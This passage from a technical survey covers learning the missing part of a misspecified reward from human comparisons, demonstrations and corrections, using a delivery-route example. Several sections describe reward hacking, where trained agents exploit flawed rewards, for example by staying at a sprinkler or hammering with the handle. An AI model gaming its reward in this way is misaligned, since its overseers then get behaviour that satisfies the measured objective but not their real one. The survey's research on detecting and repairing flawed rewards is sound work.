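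One version of the method has a proven bound on regret, which is the total amount by which the policies tried so far have fallen short of the best one. This version keeps a list of the policies that could still be the best, given the answers so far. It compares the current policy with the reference policy if both are on the list and the uncertainty of the outcome is within a constant factor C₁ of the highest for any pair on the list. Otherwise it compares the pair with the most uncertain outcome. If a trajectory's return is a weighted sum of known features and answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, regret after T rounds grows no faster than C₁√T, up to logarithmic terms and constants that depend on the problem. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore roughly halves the bound on average regret per round. Apart from the factor C₁, the bound matches an earlier one by Pacchiano, Saha and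 Lee.

The version they tested on realistic tasks has no such guarantee. Listing every policy that could still be best is intractable when the reward is a neural network, so they set C₁ to zero, which removes the list and makes the algorithm always compare the current policy with the reference policy. They also ran the full version on three tiny problems with six states each, and regret grew more slowly than √T. For those runs they had to shrink the theorem's margin of uncertainty, because with the full margin the algorithm would never have ruled out any policy.

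A weaker theorem does cover the tested algorithm. In any round where the policy has stopped changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. By then, people have compared the two policies' trajectories, and the repaired reward agrees with all their answers. The policy is optimal under the repaired reward, so its trajectories rank at least as high as the reference policy's under that reward, and therefore in people's judgement too. The proof assumes that raters never make mistakes and that they judge how far each trajectory falls short of optimal behaviour, but the simulated raters in the experiments made mistakes and judged total reward.

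Being at least as good as the reference policy can be a weak guarantee. Suppose the reference policy always drives route C. The planner starts with A, which is truly one minute better than C, and a rater who never errs prefers A. The written reward also ranks A above C, so nothing changes and the planner never discovers B. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example. A rater who sometimes errs would help here. Under the Bradley-Terry model, about 27% of answers would favour C, far more than A's ten-minute lead under the written reward predicts, and fitting those answers could push A below B.

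### A benchmark for reward hacking

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built a benchmark for studying what happens when an agent optimises a flawed reward. It has nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. They trained an agent on each flawed reward and scored it on the true one.

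Some of the rewards include the right considerations but give them the wrong weights. Others use a different measure for the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time, or measure the right thing over too narrow a range. The agent's behaviour did not become misaligned when the traffic reward penalised acceleration too lightly, so not every flaw did harm.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reused the traffic, pandemic and glucose settings and added a natural base policy to each. It found that the flawed rewards correlated with the true ones in every case, so an expert who checked one of them against ordinary behaviour would have found it reasonable. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising such a correlated reward and getting a worse true result than the base policy.

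Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their method in the same three settings and in a small gridworld where an agent waters tomatoes.

| Task | Flaw in the written reward | Behaviour it leads to | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | Imitates real governments |
| Glucose | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller |
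| Traffic | Rewards average speed | Automated cars block the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving |
| Gridworld | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler | The agent stays at the sprinkler | Waters only some of the tomatoes |

Preference-Based Reward Repair matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks within the budgets tested, and it always ended up better than its reference policy. After two updates it was well ahead on every task except traffic, where learning the whole reward from comparisons did equally well. The main results are averages over three runs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added six more runs and found that, on each task except traffic, the method's lead over every alternative that learned from comparisons was statistically significant in at least one round.

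Both changes contributed. Keeping the reference policy but using the ordinary loss gave lower and less stable results on every task. In the gridworld, the cause was the same as in the route example. Most early comparisons favored the reference policy, so the ordinary loss raised the reward for whatever that policy did. The agent then copied it and ignored the tomatoes that it had never watered. Using the new loss alone, with comparisons drawn as in Residual Reward Models, was also less efficient except in traffic. Dropping one of the two penalties hurt results only in the pandemic and glucose tasks.

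The reference policy did not have to be good, and a randomly initialised one worked almost as well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take this as evidence that the reference policy's coverage (which situations it visits compared with the current policy) matters more than its quality. A random policy is convenient in a simulator, but a delivery company could hardly use one to drive its vans.

The written reward has to contain some information for the method to work well. In a gridworld where the written reward wrongly penalised three of the nine tomatoes, the method still worked, although it needed more answers. It did not reach near-optimal performance when a random neural network replaced the written reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest learning the whole reward from comparisons in such cases.

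There are several reasons for caution about these results. All the answers were simulated, and performance in the gridworld fell when the simulated rater was made noisier, so that a pair it had judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time. The method also used many answers per round: 361 in the gridworld and traffic tasks, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for the pandemic. At five seconds per answer, one pandemic round would take almost nine hours, and a person would need longer than five seconds to judge a whole simulated pandemic. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also chose settings such as the learning rate using trajectories from policies trained on the true reward, which a real designer would not have. They did this for both repaired rewards and rewards learned from scratch, so it may not have favoured their own method, but it makes the absolute results look better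 than a designer should expect.

Training a new policy on the repaired rewards for too long can also make it perform worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that longer training gave the same or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance eventually deteriorated in the glucose task. This is probably because the correction was accurate only for behaviour close to what the raters had compared, and further optimisation led the policy away from that behaviour. The researchers advise training a new policy for about as long as policies were trained during the repair.

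### Why the two papers disagree about residuals

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran Residual Reward Models on their benchmark, where the method performed poorly even after many comparisons. This is surprising because the method had recovered from a reversed reward.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the gridworld result to limited exploration. The first policy takes the agent to the sprinkler, so every clip shows a trip there. Raters prefer the trips that pass more tomatoes, so the residual raises the reward for tomatoes along that path, and the next policy follows the same path. The agent never visits the top half of the grid, so the raters never see what it is missing. They suspect that the robot tasks went better because the written rewards there led to real progress towards the goal.

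This cannot be the whole explanation, because adding a residual still worked when the reversed reward drove the robot arm away from its goal and an agent trained on that reward alone failed. It seems more likely that comparisons in the robot tasks were informative whatever the arm did. The hidden reward rises smoothly as the hand approaches the button, so even a comparison between two bad clips usually favors getting closer to it. In the gridworld, by contrast, a tomato that the agent never visits does not affect any comparison.

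The experiments also differed in implementation. Cao and colleagues updated the reward every 5,000 steps and used short clips and a learner that reuses all its old experience. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a new policy for every update with PPO, which learns only from fresh experience. Their raters judged whole trajectories, or thirds of one in the glucose task, which makes it harder to tell which step deserved the credit. They also describe capping the residual between −1 and 1, as in the original, but do not mention rescaling the written reward. If the written reward was on a much larger scale, the residual could not have corrected it.

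Neither paper separates these factors, so it is unclear how much each matters. Running Residual Reward Models on the gridworld, with the method's original learner and scaling, would be a good start.

The two papers' results on random rewards also seem to conflict. Residual Reward Models tolerated them and Preference-Based Reward Repair did not, but the tests may have been different. Residual Reward Models used random values, which would largely average out over a clip if they were new at each step. Preference-Based Reward Repair used a random neural network, which always gives the same states a high reward, so the agent learns to seek them out.

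The delivery planner has an exploration problem. If it follows its written costs, it chooses route A every day, and comparing one day on A with another gives no information about B. Somebody has to include a different route in the comparison.

### Answers from models and from people

*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) uses AI models both to write the reward and to judge the behaviour. The language model GPT-4.1 mini writes the specified part, called the formal reward, as code. It proposes four candidates in each of five rounds, and during training the algorithm keeps the one that agrees with the most comparisons. Ni and colleagues prefer this to keeping the candidate with the highest task completion, which in a hammering task can be a reward that leads the robot to drive in the nail with the hammer's handle.

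The residual is a neural network that takes only images as input. Gemini 2.0 Flash compares pairs of short clips and estimates how far the task has progressed in each frame. The network learns from the comparisons, and an extra term in the loss keeps its rewards for individual frames roughly in proportion to the progress estimates.

The algorithm clips the formal reward and the residual to between −0.5 and 0.5 each, then adds them. Each part can then differ by at most 1 between two steps, so the residual can cancel the largest possible difference in formal reward but not reverse it. This is a stricter limit than in the other two methods.

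| Method | Written part | Behaviour compared | Who answers | Limit on the residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual Reward Models | Fixed | Clips of the agent | Scripted teacher; five people in one test | −1 to 1 per step |
| Preference-Based Reward Repair | Fixed | Agent against reference policy | Simulated rater | Penalties that fade |
| CoRe | Rewritten during training | Clips of the agent | Vision-language model | −0.5 to 0.5 per step |

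Ni and colleagues tested CoRe on ten simulated tasks, running each three times. On the seven with rigid objects, CoRe succeeded in 99.0% of attempts on average, compared with 75.5% for the best earlier method and 99.3% for the benchmark's own detailed reward. The other three tasks involved cloth, rope and water. CoRe had the best score of any automated method on all three, although the benchmark's own reward did better on cloth and water.

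Their results for each part alone are some of the best evidence for combining the two.

| Task | Formal reward only | Residual only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 59.3% | 8.7% | 100% |
| Hammer | 54.0% | 49.3% | 98.0% |
| Peg insertion | 88.0% | 36.0% | 100% |
| Average of seven rigid-object tasks | 83.4% | 59.0% | 99.0% |

Ni and colleagues also transferred policies to physical robot arms. In twenty attempts per task, CoRe opened a drawer 90% of the time, turned a dial 70% of the time and hammered in a nail 80% of the time. The next best method hammered in the nail 35% of the time.

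CoRe needed at most 500 comparisons per task, and a training run cost about $0.37 in model fees. On average, Gemini chose the clip with more progress in 51.5% of comparisons, chose the wrong clip in 15.0%, and gave no preference in the rest. CoRe discards pairs without a preference when it trains the residual, so roughly 23% of the answers it used were wrong. Residual Reward Models did badly with a smaller share of wrong answers, but those errors were spread across easy and hard comparisons. Gemini's mistakes may have been mostly on comparisons where the clips showed similar progress, and the progress estimates provided additional information.

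A more serious limitation is that Gemini compared clips only by progress on the task. Its instructions were to describe only objects directly involved in the task, ignore motion unrelated to completing it, and prefer the clip that ended closer to a picture of the goal. Ni and colleagues even made the robot arm invisible to keep the focus on the objects. A residual trained this way can fill gaps in the description of the task, but it can't capture side effects such as the robot knocking over a glass on the way. In the delivery example, this would be like asking a dispatcher to compare two days only by how many parcels arrived.

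People can notice such things, but studies that use people's real answers tend to be small. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 human comparisons of a simulated off-road vehicle driving to a goal. Raters also ticked reasons for their choice, such as a smoother path or a safer distance from obstacles. They trained a reward on the answers and added it to the task reward with a weight chosen by hand. The learned reward was fitted without the task reward, so this method too can count the same thing twice.

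With a weight of 0.2, the vehicle reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% for the task reward alone. The results also depended heavily on how the learned reward was trained. When it was fitted to the comparisons alone, the success rate was 65.0%, and three annotators who did not know which policy they were watching preferred its behaviour 23% of the time. With a penalty on large rewards and on sudden changes between steps, those figures rose to 81.7% and 82%. Adding the reasons without the penalty gave 68.3% and 67%. In these tests, a residual trained without the penalty did no better than no residual, but the tests covered only four scenes, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere.

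## Learning the missing part from demonstrations and corrections

People also reveal the residual through their actions, without having to rank options. Suppose the experts estimate that route A is four minutes faster than route B. If a driver keeps choosing B, the estimates leave out something that makes A worse by the equivalent of at least four minutes. Inverse reinforcement learning can estimate the residual from such choices if it keeps the experts' cost fixed and adjusts only the weights on the omitted considerations.

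### Matching the driver's behaviour

The most common version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, extends the Bradley-Terry assumption from two options to every possible course of action. With a fixed written reward r₀, the probability of a trajectory x is

P(x) ∝ exp( r₀(x) + θ · f(x) )

where f(x) lists the trajectory's features, added up over its steps, and θ holds their weights. The best θ makes the observed demonstrations most likely. For one demonstration, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

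f(demonstration) − average of f over trajectories drawn from the model

The written reward doesn't appear in the first term because it doesn't depend on θ. It still affects the second term by changing the probabilities the model assigns to trajectories.

Suppose the only missing feature is disturbance, which is 9 on route A, 2 on B and 0 on C, with a true weight of −1. With a weight of zero, the model predicts that the driver will take A on 98% of days, for an average disturbance of 8.9. A driver who follows the true totals, with the occasional slips that the model assumes, takes B on 94% of days and averages 2.3. The gradient is the difference between these averages, −6.6, so the weight falls until they match at −1. If the driver took B every day, the weight would settle at about −1.25, because the model assumes some slips and fits their absence with a stronger dislike of disturbance.

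The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that several reward functions can lead to the same best policy, so demonstrations alone do not identify the reward. Fixing the written part narrows the choice somewhat, because driving time already has a weight of 1 and the algorithm has to express every other cost in minutes.

The second term of the gradient takes the most computation because the algorithm must recompute the model's behavior each time θ changes. This is trivial for three routes, but for a robot it can mean retraining a policy.

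### Adapting a policy without knowing its reward

Sometimes the existing system is a policy whose reward is unknown, such as routing software trained to imitate a company's best drivers. *Residual Q-Learning* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2023) shows how to adapt such a policy to an added reward. The method assumes that the old policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's long-run value and α sets how random the choices are. We can then calculate differences in value from the probabilities without knowing the original reward. If the software picks A about 55 times as often as B, and α is 1, A must be better by log 55, or about four minutes. Adding the disturbance costs of 9 for A and 2 for B puts B three minutes ahead.

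Over many steps, the algorithm learns a residual value Q_R, which is the long-run value under the new objective minus the weighted value under the old one. It repeats the update

Q_R(s, a) ← r_R(s, a) + γ E[ α̂ log Σ exp( (Q_R(s′, a′) + ωα log π(a′|s′)) / α̂ ) ]

Here r_R is the added reward, s′ is the next state, and the sum runs over the actions a′ available there. The old policy is π, its reward has weight ω, and α̂ sets the randomness of the new policy. The old reward cancels out because log π already contains the information about it that the update uses. Since α is usually unknown too, Li, Tang and colleagues treat ωα as a single number and tune it by hand, which brings back the explicit weight of the competing-objectives reading.

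The roles here are the reverse of the delivery planner's. Demonstrations supply the original objective through the policy, and the designer writes the addition.

In a simulated parking task, Li, Tang and colleagues added a penalty for touching the boundaries of the space. Starting from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, their method raised the share of attempts without a violation from 57.6% to 96.1%, while parking success barely changed (99.1% to 98.7%). Starting from an imitation policy, it raised that share from 11.3% to 66.1% and parking success from 70.9% to 83.6%. They think the penalty helped by keeping the car inside the space once it got close.

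A policy trained directly on both rewards avoided violations in only 74.2% of attempts. The adapted policy avoided them more often, but it evidently balanced the two rewards differently from the way their sum prescribed. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute this mainly to approximation errors in the networks. They also warn that an imitation policy is reliable only in situations like those in its demonstrations, and the new policy may encounter others.

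A planning version of residual Q-learning needs much less data. *Residual-MPPI* (2024) reports comparable total rewards on three simulated robots after learning the dynamics from 2,000 steps of data, whereas residual Q-learning used 4 million steps of exploration.

The same mathematics gives another interpretation of a standard way to fine-tune language models, which maximises a learned reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show in *Residual Policy Gradient* that this kind of fine-tuning maximises the learned reward plus a hidden reward implied by the original model. The result holds only if the original model is optimal for that hidden reward, with exactly the assumed kind of randomness, and the two rewards have equal weight.

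They tested the idea on simulated robots, where these conditions hold only roughly. Their own method sets the weight on the old policy separately from the randomness of the new one. The table gives the total of the original and added rewards.

| Robot | Original policy | KL penalty | Residual Policy Gradient | Trained on both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,357 | 5,419 | 5,488 | 5,556 |
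| Hopper | 5,134 | 3,864 | 4,401 | 5,143 |
| Ant | 4,875 | 4,019 | 5,568 | 6,185 |

On Hopper, both ways of adapting the policy did worse than leaving it unchanged. On Ant, Wang and colleagues chose a weight for the old policy that was 100 times the one in the KL version. The hidden reward is therefore a useful way to think about an existing policy, but a designer can't count on recovering it accurately.

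### Learning from takeovers

Residual Q-learning requires someone to write the added reward. *MEREQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) learns it from interventions instead. A person watches the current policy, takes over when it behaves badly and hands back control when satisfied. The algorithm then adjusts the residual weights using the difference between the person's features and the policy's, and adapts the policy to the new weights with residual Q-learning. It repeats these two steps until the gradient is small. The person then supervises the updated policy, and the whole process repeats until the person is in control for less than a chosen share of the time, such as 5%.

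The algorithm can also learn from periods when the person doesn't intervene. It treats the early part of each period as good enough and adds it to the expert's data, but leaves out the last part because the person may already have been unhappy by then.

Chen, Tang and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In one, a car that changes lanes freely has to learn to keep to the right-hand lane. In the other, a robot arm that pushes a wine bottle has to learn to push near the base so that the bottle doesn't tip over. The table shows how many steps of expert control each method needed before the intervention rate fell to 5%. Both alternatives learn the whole reward with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

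| Task and expert | Residual only | Whole reward, starting from the old policy | Whole reward, starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, simulated expert | 2,252 | 4,330 | 4,363 |
| Bottle, simulated expert | 2,342 | 2,976 | 5,298 |
| Highway, human expert | 654 | 1,270 | 2,482 |
| Bottle, human expert and physical arm | 423 | 564 | 879 |

Learning only the residual needed less expert control than the other methods in every row. The advantage over starting from the old policy is clear on the highway with a simulated expert, but on the simulated bottle task the confidence intervals overlap. The human results come from only three trials per method. Still, these results are direct evidence that a residual can take less feedback to learn than a whole objective.

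However, the experiments tested a favourable case. The designer has to list the features on which the expert might differ from the old policy, and the simulated experts differed on exactly one, such as the lane. The experiments therefore measured how quickly the algorithm can learn the weight of a listed feature. They did not test corrections that no listed feature explains.

The gradient can also be biased. Chen and colleagues compare the expert's features during takeovers with the policy's average features over whole simulated runs, adjusted for length, but takeovers don't happen in average situations. If a driver takes over only near blocked loading bays, the takeovers contain more blocked bays per minute than an ordinary run does, and the algorithm could wrongly learn a preference for them. Adding the uninterrupted stretches should reduce this bias, although Chen and colleagues added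 them to get more data from each round and to stabilize training.

The stopping rule has a similar weakness. The intervention rate could be low because the policy is good or because the supervisor cannot see what is wrong with it. For example, if residents wake up after the van has passed, the driver in the van won't know to take over.

### Reading corrections together

Chen and colleagues treat each takeover as independent of the others, but people often make one correction to prepare for the next. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries towards a wet patch on a table. A person can push only one arm at a time, so pushing the first away from the wet patch squeezes or stretches the bag, and pushing the second restores its shape. An algorithm that considers only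 the first push infers that the person doesn't mind crushing the groceries.

Their method scores the sequence as a whole. Let x₁ to x_K be the planned trajectories after each of K pushes. For a candidate set of reward weights θ, the score is

D(θ) = Σ d^(K−k) R_θ(x_k) − c Σ |push_k|²

The first sum scores every intermediate plan, with a factor d that reduces the influence of earlier ones. The second penalizes effort, since people wouldn't make pushes that are unnecessary for their objective. The likelihood of the sequence is then approximately exp(D(θ) − D*(θ)), where D*(θ) is the best score possible under θ for any sequence of K pushes. Subtracting D* matters because some candidate rewards give high scores to almost any sequence. Finding D* is slow, so the researchers calculate it in advance for each candidate, which lets the robot update its beliefs during the task.

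Nine people each corrected the two arms in five episodes. The method identified the right reward 82% of the time, compared with 53% for a method that used only the final trajectory and 31% for one that treated each push as independent. With three candidate rewards, treating the pushes as independent did no better than guessing. In a simulated task with a single robot, using only the final trajectory worked about as well as using the sequence, because one person could fix nearly everything.

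These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Li, Canberk and colleagues told participants which objective to convey and the algorithm only had to choose from a short list. Their method also updates all the weights of an initial objective, but the same score would work with a fixed written reward inside R_θ. The problem the score addresses would arise for a dispatcher who edits a route one street at a time, because moving the van off a main road may put it on a narrow lane until the next edit.

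### Learning road costs for Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), the largest field study of learned costs, concerns the same kind of decision as the delivery planner's. Google's researchers learned a cost for every road segment in the world from 110 million recorded trips. Their main hand-designed baseline was predicted travel time plus manually tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

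They scored each method by how often its best route matched the driver's actual route exactly. For driving worldwide, travel time alone matched 38.9% of trips, travel time plus penalties matched 42.8%, and the learned cost matched 49.6%, about 16% more trips than travel time plus penalties. Exact matching is a strict test because one different segment counts as a failure. Average overlap with the driver's route improved less, from 69.1% to 72.1%.

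Travel time is an input feature in this system, alongside distance, speed limit, road surface and others, rather than a fixed term. Training starts from the hand-designed cost and can change how much travel time counts. The study shows that learned costs can improve on an expert's formula at a very large scale, but it did not test whether keeping the formula and learning a residual would do as well.

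One component of the final model does resemble a residual: a separate parameter for each road segment, added to the output of a neural network. These parameters start at zero, and a penalty on their size keeps most of them small. Together with the network's weights, they total 360 million. Results from nine metropolitan areas show how much the segment parameters contributed.

| Cost model | Driving routes matched exactly |
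|---|---|
| Travel time | 40.3% |
| Travel time plus penalties | 42.7% |
| Learned linear cost | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 46.3% |
| One parameter per segment | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus one parameter per segment | 50.3% |

More than half of the final model's gain over the hand-designed cost came from adding the segment parameters to the network. The choice of learning algorithm mattered much less. With both the network and the segment parameters included, the three probabilistic algorithms the researchers compared were within half a percentage point of each other.

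When the researchers looked at the largest segment parameters in several regions, they found errors in the map rather than local preferences, such as a dislike of a particular junction. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled the mistaken cost. In Spokane, the map showed a drivable road where flexible posts block the way, and the model learned a large negative reward. A segment in Syracuse was similar to the one in Nottingham, except that it is occasionally closed.

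These examples show that a residual absorbs any difference between the written cost and people's behaviour, including differences caused by mistakes in the data. This does no harm when choosing tomorrow's route, and may be exactly what a driver needs. It becomes a problem when someone interprets the residual as a measure of people's values or corrects the map. If Google removed the mistaken private-road cost in Nottingham without retraining, the positive reward would remain and could draw traffic onto the road for no reason. Because the researchers picked the most extreme parameters, the examples don't show what share of the improvement came from map errors.

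The trips also came from people navigating with the app. Many were presumably following its suggestions, so their behaviour is not independent evidence about the old cost. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* acknowledges more generally that noisy and poor routes remain in the data and lead the model to learn some rewards that do not reflect travellers' preferences.

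### Pretraining on the experts' cost

Google's researchers used the expert formula as a starting point for training. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, had tested a similar approach on urban driving. Their network uses laser scans of a vehicle's surroundings to assign a cost to driving over each spot. They first trained it to reproduce a hand-written cost, then refined it on 25,000 demonstrations from 13 drivers.

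Pretraining helps because demonstrations cover so little of the map. The gradient compares how often the driver and the planner visit each place, so it gives no direct information about places that neither visits. But the hand-written cost gives the network a target everywhere. On one measure of the distance between predicted and actual paths, where lower is better, the hand-written cost scored 0.286, the network without pretraining 0.218 and the pretrained network 0.182.

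The hand-written cost applied a threshold to the range of heights within each small area. It was cautious, but it wrongly ruled out slopes and underpasses and could miss stairs, whose individual steps fit under the threshold. After refinement, the pretrained network treated slopes as passable and stairs as obstacles. It also made fewer unsafe mistakes than the network without pretraining, though more than the hand-written cost.

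Pretraining and adding a residual both start from the experts' knowledge, but refinement can overwrite any part of a pretrained network, and afterwards nobody can separate the experts' contribution from the learned one. A residual keeps the two apart, which would have helped in Nottingham. However, a pretrained network can reuse features it learned from the experts' cost, while a separate residual network has to learn its own.

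Wulfmeier and colleagues suggested learning a residual in future work, reasoning that it would only need to represent what the expert had not considered. The residual did better than fine-tuning in Cao and colleagues' test on the button task, described earlier, but that test used comparisons for the second stage. The result may not carry over to demonstrations, where both stages can use the same loss.

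### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made inverse reinforcement learning more efficient and applied it to language models, but the methods mostly learn a whole reward. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, reduce the number of sample trajectories that the maximum-entropy method needs by generating them with an optimal controller. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, train a classifier to distinguish expert answers from a language model's own, and so learn a reward over a small set of response features. This reward improved results even for models that had already been trained on expert answers. A designer could add it to a written reward because it is explicit and has few features, although the two might then count the same consideration twice.

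Many robotics researchers now apply the idea of a residual to actions by keeping an existing policy and training a second one to adjust each of its movements. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses human interventions to find useful adjustments in states where the original policy fails. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) penalises large adjustments so that the robot stays close to what it learned from demonstrations. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) learns adjustments by imitation alone and presents not having to design a reward as an advantage.

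That is an advantage when the aim is to make one robot do one task reliably. The designer doesn't need a list of features, and the algorithm doesn't have to solve a decision problem each time a weight changes. But an adjustment to an action doesn't include the reason for the change, so it may stop being appropriate when the situation changes. If the delivery company switched to electric vans with different speeds and ranges, it might have to collect its drivers' steering corrections again, whereas a learned cost for blocking a loading bay would still apply.

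## What feedback cannot settle about the missing part

Different residuals can fit the same feedback equally well, no matter how much people provide. Some of these differences are harmless because the residuals all lead to the same decisions. Others cause harm only when the traffic changes, a road opens or the planner tries something new.

### Constants and potentials

The simplest example is a residual that is five minutes too high at every step. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot detect this error because both totals rise by the same amount. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) therefore describes the model's values as not identifiable (more than one set of values gives the same probabilities) without an added constraint, such as requiring the values to sum to zero.

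This kind of error does not affect decisions when every policy runs for the same number of steps. But if the planner can cancel the last deliveries of the day, an extra five minutes per step favors cancelling them.

There is a larger family of changes that leave decisions alone. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered adding this term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

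F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem is that every optimal policy under the new reward is also optimal under the old one, and vice versa. To see why, add up the discounted terms along a trajectory that starts in s₀:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If Φ is bounded, the last uncancelled term shrinks to zero because γ is less than 1. The return therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so all policies keep their order, including nearly optimal ones. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added term without this form changes the best policy in some decision problem.

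Klassen's (2016) slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the converse with a bicycle. Each step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. A designer adds a reward of 3 for every step towards the goal but no penalty for a step away from it. Riding forward and back then earns 2 − 1 = 1 each time, so the bicycle can accumulate unlimited reward without reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses potentials that rise by 3 at each stage, a step back loses the 3 again and the loop earns −2. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered the same problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point.

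The theorem also limits what anyone can infer from a learned residual. Suppose route A has two legs, with no discounting within a day, and all nine minutes of disturbance occur on the second leg, which passes a block of flats. A potential of −9 at the halfway point moves the whole disturbance cost to the first leg, which passes only warehouses. Route A's total stays the same, so comparisons of whole days fit both versions. An auditor who read the second version would look for complaints on the wrong street. If the city built a bypass around the warehouses, a planner using that version, with no residual for the bypass, would treat the new route as free of disturbance, although the van would still pass the flats.

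### How much each kind of feedback leaves open

Comparing the two legs separately would reveal where the disturbance occurs. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out in general how far unlimited feedback of each kind narrows down a reward. They grouped together rewards that would produce the same feedback. The feedback is sufficient for a purpose, such as finding the best policy, if all the rewards within each group lead to the same result.

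| Unlimited feedback | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of stretches of any length | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete trajectories | Potentials that are equal in all starting states; rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | At least the same, plus the scale of the reward |
| Demonstrations in which better actions are more likely (softmax) | All potentials; how an action's reward is spread over its possible outcomes; rewards for unreachable transitions |
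| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states visited |

The result in the first row holds only if people also compare clips of different lengths, including a single step against an empty clip. If all clips have the same length, the comparisons don't determine the constant.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that most kinds of feedback are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment where people gave the feedback. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are uncertain, because you can't tell from a ranking of outcomes whether a gamble between the best and the worst is better than a safe middle option.

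The guarantee can fail when the environment changes. Suppose a loading bay on route A is occupied on half of all days, and the van causes 18 minutes of trouble on those days and none on the others. A flat residual of 9 minutes has the same average, so a driver who picks a route before seeing the bay makes the same choice under either residual. If the bay is later always free, A's true total falls to 30 minutes, the lowest of the three original routes. A planner with the flat residual still estimates A's total at 39 minutes and chooses B.

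Skalse and colleagues proved an extreme version of this. Wherever the transition probabilities change, some reward fits the original demonstrations and has whatever average values we choose in the new environment. The result requires rewards that depend on the next state. Making the residual depend only on the state and action removes this ambiguity, but the residual then can't represent a cost that depends on whether the bay turns out to be free.

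### The exchange rate between answers and minutes

Comparisons reveal more about the missing part when the rater sometimes makes errors. If a dispatcher chose B over A every time, the answers would show that B is better but not by how much. When the dispatcher sometimes chooses A, the Bradley-Terry model uses the frequency of those choices to estimate how much better B is. Comparisons therefore measure reward in units of the rater's inconsistency, whereas the specified part is in minutes or money.

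*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers how a user weighs several quality scores from pairwise choices. The choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of the weights to a "temperature" (one divided by the slope of the logistic function). Doubling both leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the choices cannot determine the scale of the weights. The paper fixes the scale by requiring the weights to sum to 1. This works when an algorithm learns the whole reward, because multiplying that reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy. In a split objective, the expert-specified part keeps its own scale, so scaling the learned part wrongly can change the decision.

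Suppose a dispatcher's answers follow a logistic curve with slope 0.5. B is truly three minutes better than A, so the dispatcher prefers B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 × 3)), or 81.8% of the time. An analyst who assumes a slope of 1 infers from that frequency that B is only 1.5 minutes better. The written cost rates A as four minutes faster, so the analyst estimates the residual gap at 5.5 minutes instead of the true 7.

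| | Ordinary day | Day when A is 6 minutes faster |
|---|---|---|
| B's true lead, in minutes | 7 − 4 = 3 | 7 − 6 = 1 |
| B's estimated lead, in minutes | 5.5 − 4 = 1.5 | 5.5 − 6 = −0.5 |
| Planner's choice | B (right) | A (wrong) |

The mistake doesn't show on ordinary days, and collecting more answers on ordinary days only makes the analyst more certain of the wrong figure.

What fixes the slope is variation in the written cost. Write the log-odds of choosing B, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by A's, as

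log-odds of B = slope × (residual gap − written gap)

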